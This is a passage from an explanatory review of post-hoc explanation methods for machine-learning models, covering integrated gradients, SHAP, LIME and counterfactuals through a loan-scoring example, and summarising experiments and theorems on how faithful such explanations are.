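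IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change. As with SHAP, the contributions always sum to the difference between the two scores. Programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the sum and add points if it doesn't match the difference.

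The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image. The closest equivalent in the loan example is the applicant with neither advantage. With this baseline, income again gets +20 and debt gets 0. The method multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so an input that equals its baseline value always gets 0. With a black baseline, the black pixels of an image therefore get 0 too, even if the model's output depends on those pixels being dark.

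For the loan formula, integrated gradients and SHAP agree whenever they use the same reference case, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a reference case of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input, since it is always the smaller one along the line between the two cases. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

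### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual, a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and search for an altered applicant x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the score the applicant would like and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

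d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the median on input k. If it is 10,000 euros for income and 2,000 for debt, earning 5,000 more adds 0.5 to the distance and repaying 3,000 of debt adds 1.5, so the search would prefer the raise. Adding up absolute differences is also what tends to leave most inputs unchanged.

For the refused applicant, the counterfactual is "with low debt you would have scored 90, and we would have approved the loan". A search that allowed in-between values and aimed for a score of exactly 60 would return a meaningless low-debt value of 0.4.

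Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a network that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Race was 0 or 1 in the data, but the first counterfactuals contained values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then fixed race at 0 and at 1 in separate searches and kept the result closer to the student's original data. The results also depended on how they measured distance. With plain squared differences, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4 to reach an average prediction. After they adjusted for how much each input varies, the same student needed 2.9 and a much better exam score.

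If the search for a counterfactual succeeds, the resulting statement is true of the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But it covers only part of what the model does. The refused applicant's counterfactual doesn't mention income, although low debt without a steady income would have scored only 30. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. A counterfactual also doesn't show that the applicant can make the change, or that no other change would work. The user therefore has to choose the target, the distance and which inputs may vary, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

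### Different questions about one refusal

The refused applicant could receive any of these results:

| Method | Steady income | Debt | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 40 | 30 for low debt | Average difference each advantage makes across all applicants |
| SHAP, all four kinds as background | +15 | −20 | How the score came to differ from the average |
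| SHAP or integrated gradients, neither advantage as reference | +20 | 0 | How the score came to differ from the lowest one |
| Gradient of the loan formula | 20 | 50 for low debt | Effect of a very small change, per unit |
| Counterfactual | No change | Low debt, for a score of 90 | A change that would have led to approval |

Income looks more important than debt in the first row and less important in the second, but neither result is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if both methods used the same reference and the same way of removing inputs.

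### When the results recover the model

The choice of method matters much less for a linear model with weights wⱼ. The gradient is the weight, interventional SHAP gives wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ), and integrated gradients give wⱼ × (xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the weights. Without its interaction, the loan formula would be 20 + 20 × I + 10 × D, with an average of 35. SHAP would then give income +10 and debt −5. Each value is half the size of its weight because each advantage is present in half of the background.

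SHAP also recovers additive models, which can have a curve instead of a fixed weight for each input. An input's contribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value, minus the average height. With enough applicants, someone could redraw every curve from the SHAP values alone.

Interactions break this correspondence. The average applicant gets 10 points from the loan model's interaction term and the refused applicant gets none. SHAP divides the missing 10 points into +5 for income and −15 for debt, then adds them to the separate effects of +10 and −5. The resulting +15 and −20 don't show how much came from the interaction. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can also mislead, because it produces artefacts on decision trees, which often contain many interactions.

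### Why people use them, and which versions

Post-hoc methods are attractive mainly because they let a company keep its most accurate model. LIME, Kernel SHAP and some counterfactual searches need only to run the model, so they also work on systems bought from a vendor and on future types of model. Ribeiro and colleagues add that the explanation can use concepts people understand, such as words, when the model works with long lists of numbers. A team can also use one method to compare several models.

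Researchers have also used post-hoc methods to find errors in models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours in a molecule were getting identical attributions, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. Even an incomplete explanation can be useful in this way, because a developer can follow it up by inspecting the data or the code.

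Despite these successes, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that, under their definition of an informative explanation, post-hoc methods cannot explain every model without losing accuracy.

The version of SHAP people use depends mostly on the model. For boosted trees it is usually TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values exactly in a number of steps proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, this product is about 400,000, while a direct calculation with 30 inputs would need about a billion sets of inputs. TreeSHAP has an interventional mode, which uses a background dataset, and a path-dependent mode, which uses the distribution of training cases through each tree. The two modes can give different values when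 inputs are correlated.

For neural networks, GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines from the data. In the loan example, this again gives +15 and −20. Kernel SHAP is the usual choice when no faster version applies. For linear models, the SHAP software library can compute both the interventional and the observational version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used the library to compare these two versions on four prediction tasks with US census data.

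Two of the ten methods that Sovrano and colleagues scored, DiCE and Anchors, are closely related to the ones above. DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once. Anchors searches for a short rule that almost guarantees the same decision whatever the other inputs are. For the refused applicant, the rule would be "high debt", because the lender refuses everyone with high debt.

People need to know more than the method's name to reproduce or challenge an explanation. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the numbers. A lender could similarly record the SHAP version and background data used for each notice it sends.

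## What do experiments show about the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations?

If a lender records its SHAP settings, other people can reproduce its explanations, but they can reproduce a wrong explanation just as easily. To test faithfulness directly, a researcher would have to compare an explanation with the true reasons for the model's output, which nobody knows for a black box. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that people would not need a method to estimate which inputs mattered to a model if they already knew.

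Researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. They scramble a model to see whether its explanations change, delete the inputs that a method ranks highest, or build cases with a known answer. They also compare explanations of similar cases and explanations from different methods. These tests have exposed real failures, but later work has found faults in the tests too.

### Scrambling the model

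If a method explains what a model has learned, its output should change when someone destroys that learning. A tool that printed "high debt" for every refused applicant with high debt, without ever running the lender's model, would happen to be right about that model. But it would print the same reason if someone replaced all the model's scores with random numbers, so its output can't depend on the model.

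In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on methods that highlight parts of an image. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels.

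Plain gradients changed as they should when parts of the network were randomized, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer to mark broad regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that nobody should judge such maps by eye.

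*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object. The researchers built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its map differed from the random network's, so it passed the test. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation more than it weakens the test, because the images were artificial and a method should still respond to the model on ordinary ones.

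Passing these checks also proves little about whether a method is faithful. A method that reported every weight of a linear model with the wrong sign would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did, but it would always be wrong. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Their overview of published results does not cover LIME, Kernel SHAP or TreeSHAP, the methods a lender is most likely to use. LIME and Kernel SHAP would probably pass, because they work from the model's scores and different scores normally give different attributions.

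### Deleting inputs and retraining

A simple way to test a ranking of inputs by importance is to delete the top ones and see how much worse the model performs. But the model may fail because a photograph with many pixels greyed out is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with a network that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

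The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and then trains new networks on the altered images. The study that introduced it tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of images, training five networks for each version of the data. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than chance, because deleting their top-ranked pixels hurt the new networks less than deleting random pixels did. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was no better. Two closely related methods did far better than chance, one that averages the squared gradients and another, VarGrad, that takes the variance of the gradients.

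*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the test on a set of small images. Integrated gradients again did poorly, while Grad-CAM and the paper's new method were among the best.

Retraining also has a weakness, because the new network is not the one that the method explained. In the earlier lender example, the background data show savings for exactly the people with low debt. If a tester deletes the debt column and retrains, the new model can use savings instead and lose no accuracy. The tester would then wrongly conclude that debt had not mattered to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone, which is why they delete between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

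*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR scores are persistently biased towards blurry maps. This bias may have helped the two winning methods, which tended to delete whole objects, because a retrained network can often fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels. It doesn't explain why gradients scored worse than random deletion, since random deletion scatters its gaps as widely as possible. Plain gradients passed the scrambling test, so their low ROAR score doesn't mean they are unrelated to the model.

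### Planting a known answer

Researchers can also create data for which they know the right explanation. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) tests LIME and SHAP with XAI-Bench, a program that generates artificial tables with known feature importances. One of its formulas is linear, and another sums a separate curve for each input. SHAP recovers additive models exactly, so a good score on these formulas would be weak evidence of faithfulness on models with interactions.

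In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) derived the correct explanations from the trained model itself. They generated images, tables and time series whose parts could be removed cleanly, then removed one part at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. They compared nine widely used explanation methods with these measured effects and found significant limitations.

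Even this design needs a definition of importance. The approved applicant in the loan example scores 90. Removing only the steady income lowers the score by 60 points, and removing only the low debt lowers it by 50. These effects add up to 110 points, although an applicant with neither advantage scores only 70 points lower. With that applicant as the baseline, SHAP assigns 40 points to income and 30 to debt. Both numbers differ from the measured effects, yet SHAP has divided the 70 points correctly by its own rule.

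A test of SHAP inside a neural network also gave weak results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 internal features, patterns of activity that a program had extracted from the network. The researchers changed the features directly and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the attributions' correlation with the size of the effects was 0.26 in a linear setting and 0.28 in a non-linear one. SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effects in either setting. In the linear setting, the model's own weights predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

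*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods on text in which neither particular words nor their positions indicated the correct label, so any systematic preference in the attributions would be a warning sign. The methods showed such preferences for both words and positions.

### Similar cases, different explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. For a case x with the list of attributions e(x), they measured instability as

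L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where x′ ranges over cases close to x. A large value means that a tiny change in the case can change the explanation a great deal.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. With handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the network's confidence but sometimes changed the explanation dramatically. In another test, a hardly visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the network's confidence from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the saliency map looked remarkably different. Methods that only query the model were less stable overall than those based on gradients. The measure of instability uses the worst nearby case, so it doesn't show how unstable a typical explanation is.

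Part of the problem is chance. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it draws new random variations each time it runs and can return different explanations for the same applicant. Drawing more variations can reduce this noise.

Smoothing also makes explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved limits on the instability of SmoothGrad and a version of LIME. Averaging over a wider area tightens the limit, but the explanation then describes that whole area and not just the individual case. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved robustness guarantees for several methods, including SHAP, that depend on how smooth the model is. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*,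 goes too far in arguing that instability is structural and no method can correct it, though the correction involves a trade-off for a model whose predictions change abruptly.

Faithful explanations can also be unstable, differing sharply between similar people. Suppose the lender counts an income as steady after 24 months in the same job. Two applicants with high debt have worked for 23 and 24 months, and the lender refuses both. Paying off the debt would get a loan for the applicant with 24 months, but the other would score only 30 and still be refused. Accurate explanations for the two therefore have to differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognised this issue and suggested that someone debugging a model may want to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the world may want only the stable patterns.

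*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanation methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple kinds of model for which researchers can calculate the correct contributions. LIME came closest to the correct contributions but was the least stable method. SHAP was the most stable by a measure like the one above.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The data scientists minded when the methods named different top inputs, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

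The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, text and images. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict the risk category assigned by COMPAS. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these seven inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 inputs. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both scored the same large patches (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, showed almost no agreement (0.001).

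In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, often because of its theory or its popularity for tabular data. The paper also reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had faced such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

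Later studies have found more sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, stresses that a single method can give conflicting explanations when the user changes its settings. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlated inputs can produce conflicting attributions even when the model has no interactions between inputs, and it searches for groups of cases on which the methods agree.

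*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept SHAP fixed, varied the model, and found that models that made the same predictions got different explanations. This is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. If one loan model uses debt and another uses savings, their explanations should differ even if they make the same decisions on the lender's background data.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

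### When the measures disagree

Comparing methods can't show which is right, so researchers also score explanations with faithfulness metrics. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, and they report that studies of the metrics have repeatedly found them unreliable.

One common metric replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with baseline values and measures how much the output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that which explanation methods score best depends heavily on the baseline. For the refused loan applicant, an explanation that names steady income scores higher if the baseline is an applicant with neither steady income nor low debt, and one that names high debt scores higher if the baseline is an approved applicant. SHAP's ranking of inputs depends in the same way on its own baseline, called the background,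 so SHAP produces the higher-scoring explanation in both cases if it uses the same baseline as the metric.

Metrics can also conflict because they measure different things. Sufficiency measures whether the stated reason is enough to produce the output, and comprehensiveness measures whether the output depends on that reason. If a lender refuses everyone with high debt, "high debt" is a sufficient explanation for refusing an applicant who has high debt and no steady income. But if the lender would have refused this applicant for the lack of steady income alone, the explanation fails on comprehensiveness.

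Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with infidelity, the average squared difference between the output changes an explanation predicts and those that occur. The paper concludes that faithfulness is a single but incomplete requirement, which users must complete according to the explanation's purpose.

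One case study is a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure ranks fixed-length lists of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. The form and purpose of the notice justify some of the design choices, but the procedure's mathematical properties do not settle the rest. A bank could therefore report a high faithfulness score without showing that it used the right test.

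### Which methods do best on which data

The evidence supports different methods for different data, and some of the recommendations rest on theory more than on benchmarks.

| Data | Best-supported methods | Basis | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, tree models | Interventional TreeSHAP | Exact calculation; recommended by Sarpong and Commey | Exact values still depend on the background |
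| Tables, simple probability models | LIME for accuracy, SHAP for stability | Known contributions in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* | People can read many such models directly |
| Images | Grad-CAM; VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad | Scrambling test for Grad-CAM; remove-and-retrain for all three | Remove-and-retrain favours blurry maps |
| Text | No clear leader | Strong disagreement in Krishna and colleagues | Results may differ for newer language models |
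| Time series | No clear leader | Limitations found by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Few tests with known answers |

For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a test in which developers plant a telltale word, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. The test suits a team looking for a particular flaw better than one that doesn't know what might be wrong.

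### What defenders reply

Defenders reply that methods that answer different questions should disagree. Sarpong and Commey write that it would be strange if a plain gradient and Kernel SHAP agreed. They want researchers to check that both methods use the same reference, explain the same output and have little sampling error before reporting a conflict. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model and offers visual tools for exploring it.

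Krishna and colleagues' own data support this reply. Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions. Much of the disagreement on the COMPAS data is therefore to be expected from their formulas.

Defenders also blame misuse. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on a baseline as a failure only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. They add that a black baseline is almost always wrong for images. Hooker and colleagues used one, which may have worsened the results for integrated gradients. But plain gradients and guided backpropagation need no baseline, and with 90% of the pixels deleted, the three methods' results were within about five percentage points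 of each other. Günther and colleagues note that a company can also arrange for its model's explanations to look harmless. A reassuring explanation from the company is therefore weak evidence.

These replies account for much of the disagreement between methods, but for less of the other evidence. LIME can produce two different explanations of the same prediction with the same settings, which Sarpong and Commey would class as instability in the method. SHAP's weak match with the measured effects of the 116 features is also hard to attribute to a difference in question, because the researchers were testing whether SHAP could identify the features that have an effect. Most of the practitioners who had met conflicting explanations chose between them by habit or didn't know how to choose, so misuse may be common. A refused applicant is in a worse position, because a letter that lists "high debt"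 and "short employment" doesn't show which comparison produced the list.

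## Can any post-hoc method be faithful to a complex model?

Experiments can show that current methods fail, but not whether a better method would succeed. Several researchers have tried to settle this by proof, and their results suggest that a short explanation is unlikely to match everything a complex model does. A narrow statement about one applicant can still be true, but according to the proofs, it often tells the applicant nothing about the model beyond that case unless the model is fairly regular or the explanation comes with a guarantee about similar cases.

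### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, it would compute the same thing, and a lender could replace the black box with it. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and users can't tell where.

The argument works only if no simpler function gives the same scores. This isn't true of the three boosted trees in the loan example, because the one-line formula reproduces all their scores. Rudin answers that such a model was interpretable all along. This is fair, but it limits the argument to models with no short equivalent.

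Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a formal version that covers systems such as chatbots and image generators. Apart from small terms, they showed that

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the correct outputs.

The error is the model's average log perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, any completely faithful explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their inequality barely constrains explanations of lending decisions, because a short program can always produce a yes-or-no answer, so the right-hand side is tiny however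 complicated the model is.

Rudin's argument also assumes that an explanation is meant to imitate the whole model. "With low debt you would have scored 90" is true, even though it leaves out almost everything about the loan model. An incomplete explanation is false only if it is presented as covering more than it does. A LIME surrogate is presented as covering every case near the applicant, and the equally weighted one gives the refused applicant 50 points instead of 40, so Rudin's argument applies to it. SHAP values and counterfactuals can be correct facts about the model, but people can still draw wrong conclusions from them. Rudin would call many such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

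Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much. In one of her examples, the saliency map of a dog photograph looks essentially the same whether it shows the evidence for a Siberian husky or for a transverse flute. The map shows which part of the image the network uses, but not how the network uses it.

### Simplification in science

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which helps people understand how gases behave even though it treats molecules as if they never interacted. He grants that a LIME surrogate computes a different function from the model and sometimes makes different predictions, but argues that it can still give people significant understanding. A good idealisation makes a system simple enough to grasp, shows which factors make no difference, and isolates one causal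 pattern among many. In Fleisher's view, a surrogate that points to an applicant's debt ratio can do the same.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is no objection but thinks some falsehoods do harm. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The 5 km limit saved computation but put too much of the blame on farms, and it was later dropped.

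Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation under which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. One way to check an explanation is to remove every input it treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. "High debt" passes for the refused applicant, because the lender refuses everyone with high debt, but "low debt" fails for an approved applicant, because the approval also depends on a steady income. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to explanation methods, but she concluded from other evidence that they don't reliably pass it. That evidence included LIME and SHAP explanations that researchers had manipulated to hide the most important input.

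Physicists also know when the gas law breaks down, for example at high pressure, and they have other equations for those conditions. A refused applicant who receives a list of reasons isn't told when the method that produced it breaks down. Fleisher holds that the reason a lender gives must be the one that drove the decision. His comparison is therefore a better defense of developers who use LIME to study a model than of lenders who use it to write refusal letters.

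### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the score's difference from the average. Linearity means that, in an additive model, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

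Suppose three lenders score applicants only by years in their current job, and each lender's score changes linearly between the values below. The applicant has been in their job for four years, and the reference is someone who has just started.

| Years in job | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| 4 (applicant) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
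| Attribution | +20 | +20 | 0 |

When a model has only one input, a complete method has to report the applicant's score minus the reference score as that input's attribution. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although another year in the job would raise the score in A and lower it in B. Model C treats everyone with three to five years in the job the same way model A does, yet the two models' attributions differ. An applicant who read model C's attribution of 0 as "years in the job don't matter" would be wrong.

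Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any complete and linear method. If a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether the score would rise or fall, its worst-case accuracy on models whose score would rise and its worst-case accuracy on models whose score would fall add up to at most 100%, the same total a coin toss achieves.

The theorem has three conditions. The input must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover the original loan table. The background must include cases outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

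A plain gradient gives the correct answer for small enough changes. At four years, the gradient is +5 in model A and −10 in model B. SHAP and integrated gradients do worse because they also depend on the model's behavior on the reference cases, which may be nothing like the applicant.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance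 on images.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. In an example with ten inputs and a limit on how fast the score can change, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to those inputs, with no false alarms. A lender could easily run that many queries, but an applicant couldn't. LIME and Kernel SHAP also query the model, but they may use the answers inefficiently. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) found in *The Query Channel* that standard fitting procedures like those in LIME and Kernel SHAP failed over a range of numbers of queries that were, in theory, large enough for a reliable explanation.

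### How much an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether an explanation tells a person anything more about the model once they know its decision.

Given what a person already knows, the model could be any of a set of functions. The decision eliminates every function that would have decided this case differently. The explanation then eliminates any remaining function for which it would be incorrect. An explanation that eliminates none of them is trivial, even if it is perfectly faithful, as with "Your score was too low".

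An explanation is informative only if the set of functions consistent with it is less complex than the original set, so ruling out a few odd functions is not enough. Günther and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best-fitting function in a set matches coin-toss labels on randomly drawn cases, averaged over many draws. A set that can match almost any labels is very complex, so knowing that the model belongs to it reveals little about the model.

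For four kinds of loan applicant, there are 16 possible tables of approvals and refusals, and whatever the four coin tosses, one of the tables matches them all. Learning that the lender refuses applicants with a steady income and high debt leaves eight tables, and the best of these matches 3.5 of the four tosses on average. Learning that low debt would have led to approval leaves four tables and lowers the average to 3, so the counterfactual is informative because it reduces the complexity.

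Now suppose that income and debt can take any value and the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The same kind of counterfactual fixes the decision at one more point. Randomly drawn cases almost never land exactly on that point, so the trees consistent with it match the coin tosses as well as before, and the counterfactual is uninformative even though it is true.

Günther and colleagues proved similar results for four kinds of explanation:

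| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or a linear one with tiny wiggles | The gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
| SHAP, interventional | A tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | The trees have a depth limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The trees have a depth limit, or the anchor has no exceptions |
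| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The trees have a depth limit, or no closer case would change the decision |

Gradients fail because someone could give a function any slope in a tiny area around the applicant while leaving it almost unchanged everywhere else. This doesn't work for SHAP, which uses the whole background dataset. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its scores for cases that match the applicant exactly on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can confine those cases to very small leaves and give any scores elsewhere.

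The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP recovers their curves exactly. But one applicant's SHAP values give only one point on each curve, and if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, that point does not constrain the rest of the curve.

An explanation becomes informative if it covers a region rather than a point. An anchor without exceptions, such as "the lender refuses everyone with high debt", covers a region. So does the closest possible counterfactual, because it implies that the lender would refuse everyone more similar to the applicant than the counterfactual is. But search programs usually return a nearby approved case without proving that it is the closest. A gradient could cover a region if the developer certified that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant.

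### Shapley values and correlated inputs

Some problems with Shapley values don't depend on how complex the model is. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines how a redundant input affects observational SHAP. In the loan example, savings were redundant, and adding them as an input lowered income's contribution although every score stayed the same. Two auditors could therefore report different results for the same model if only one of them counted savings as an input.

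Interventional SHAP avoids this, but its use of impossible cases makes it easy to manipulate. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers built models to discriminate illegally against real people but behave differently on the artificial cases Kernel SHAP creates, so the resulting explanations looked fair.

Correlated features are a problem for other rankings too. If debt and savings are nearly interchangeable, one model may rely on debt and another, equally accurate, on savings. A faithful ranking would then have to change when the lender switches models, so it wouldn't be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. This limitation is acceptable for a refused applicant, who needs an explanation of the model the lender actually used.

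Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise another objection, that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. They call an input relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of inputs that guarantees the decision. High debt guarantees a refusal by itself, so steady income is irrelevant to the refused applicant's case, yet SHAP gives it +15. Their own example of an irrelevant input is the first of four yes-or-no inputs in a small decision tree, where changing any one of the other three flips the decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant input can get a Shapley value of exactly zero.

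These values measure something different, namely how the score came to differ from the average, so calling them incorrect goes too far. But an applicant who treats the ranking as a list of things to fix could start with the wrong one. It is unclear how often this happens. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no inputs but leaves their frequency to future research.

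### How far the theorems reach

Lenders use trees of limited depth. A model with 500 boosted trees, each five questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree at most 2,500 questions deep. Günther and colleagues' theorem implies that SHAP would give an informative explanation to someone who knows this limit. But their proof requires at least 2²⁵⁰⁰ random cases before the complexity is sure to fall, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the applicant learns anything useful. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects information but doesn't measure how much there is.

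Trained models may also be smoother than the theorems allow for. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly, which is what makes gradients informative. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients did well on some tabular datasets because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. But they found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on ordinary trained networks.

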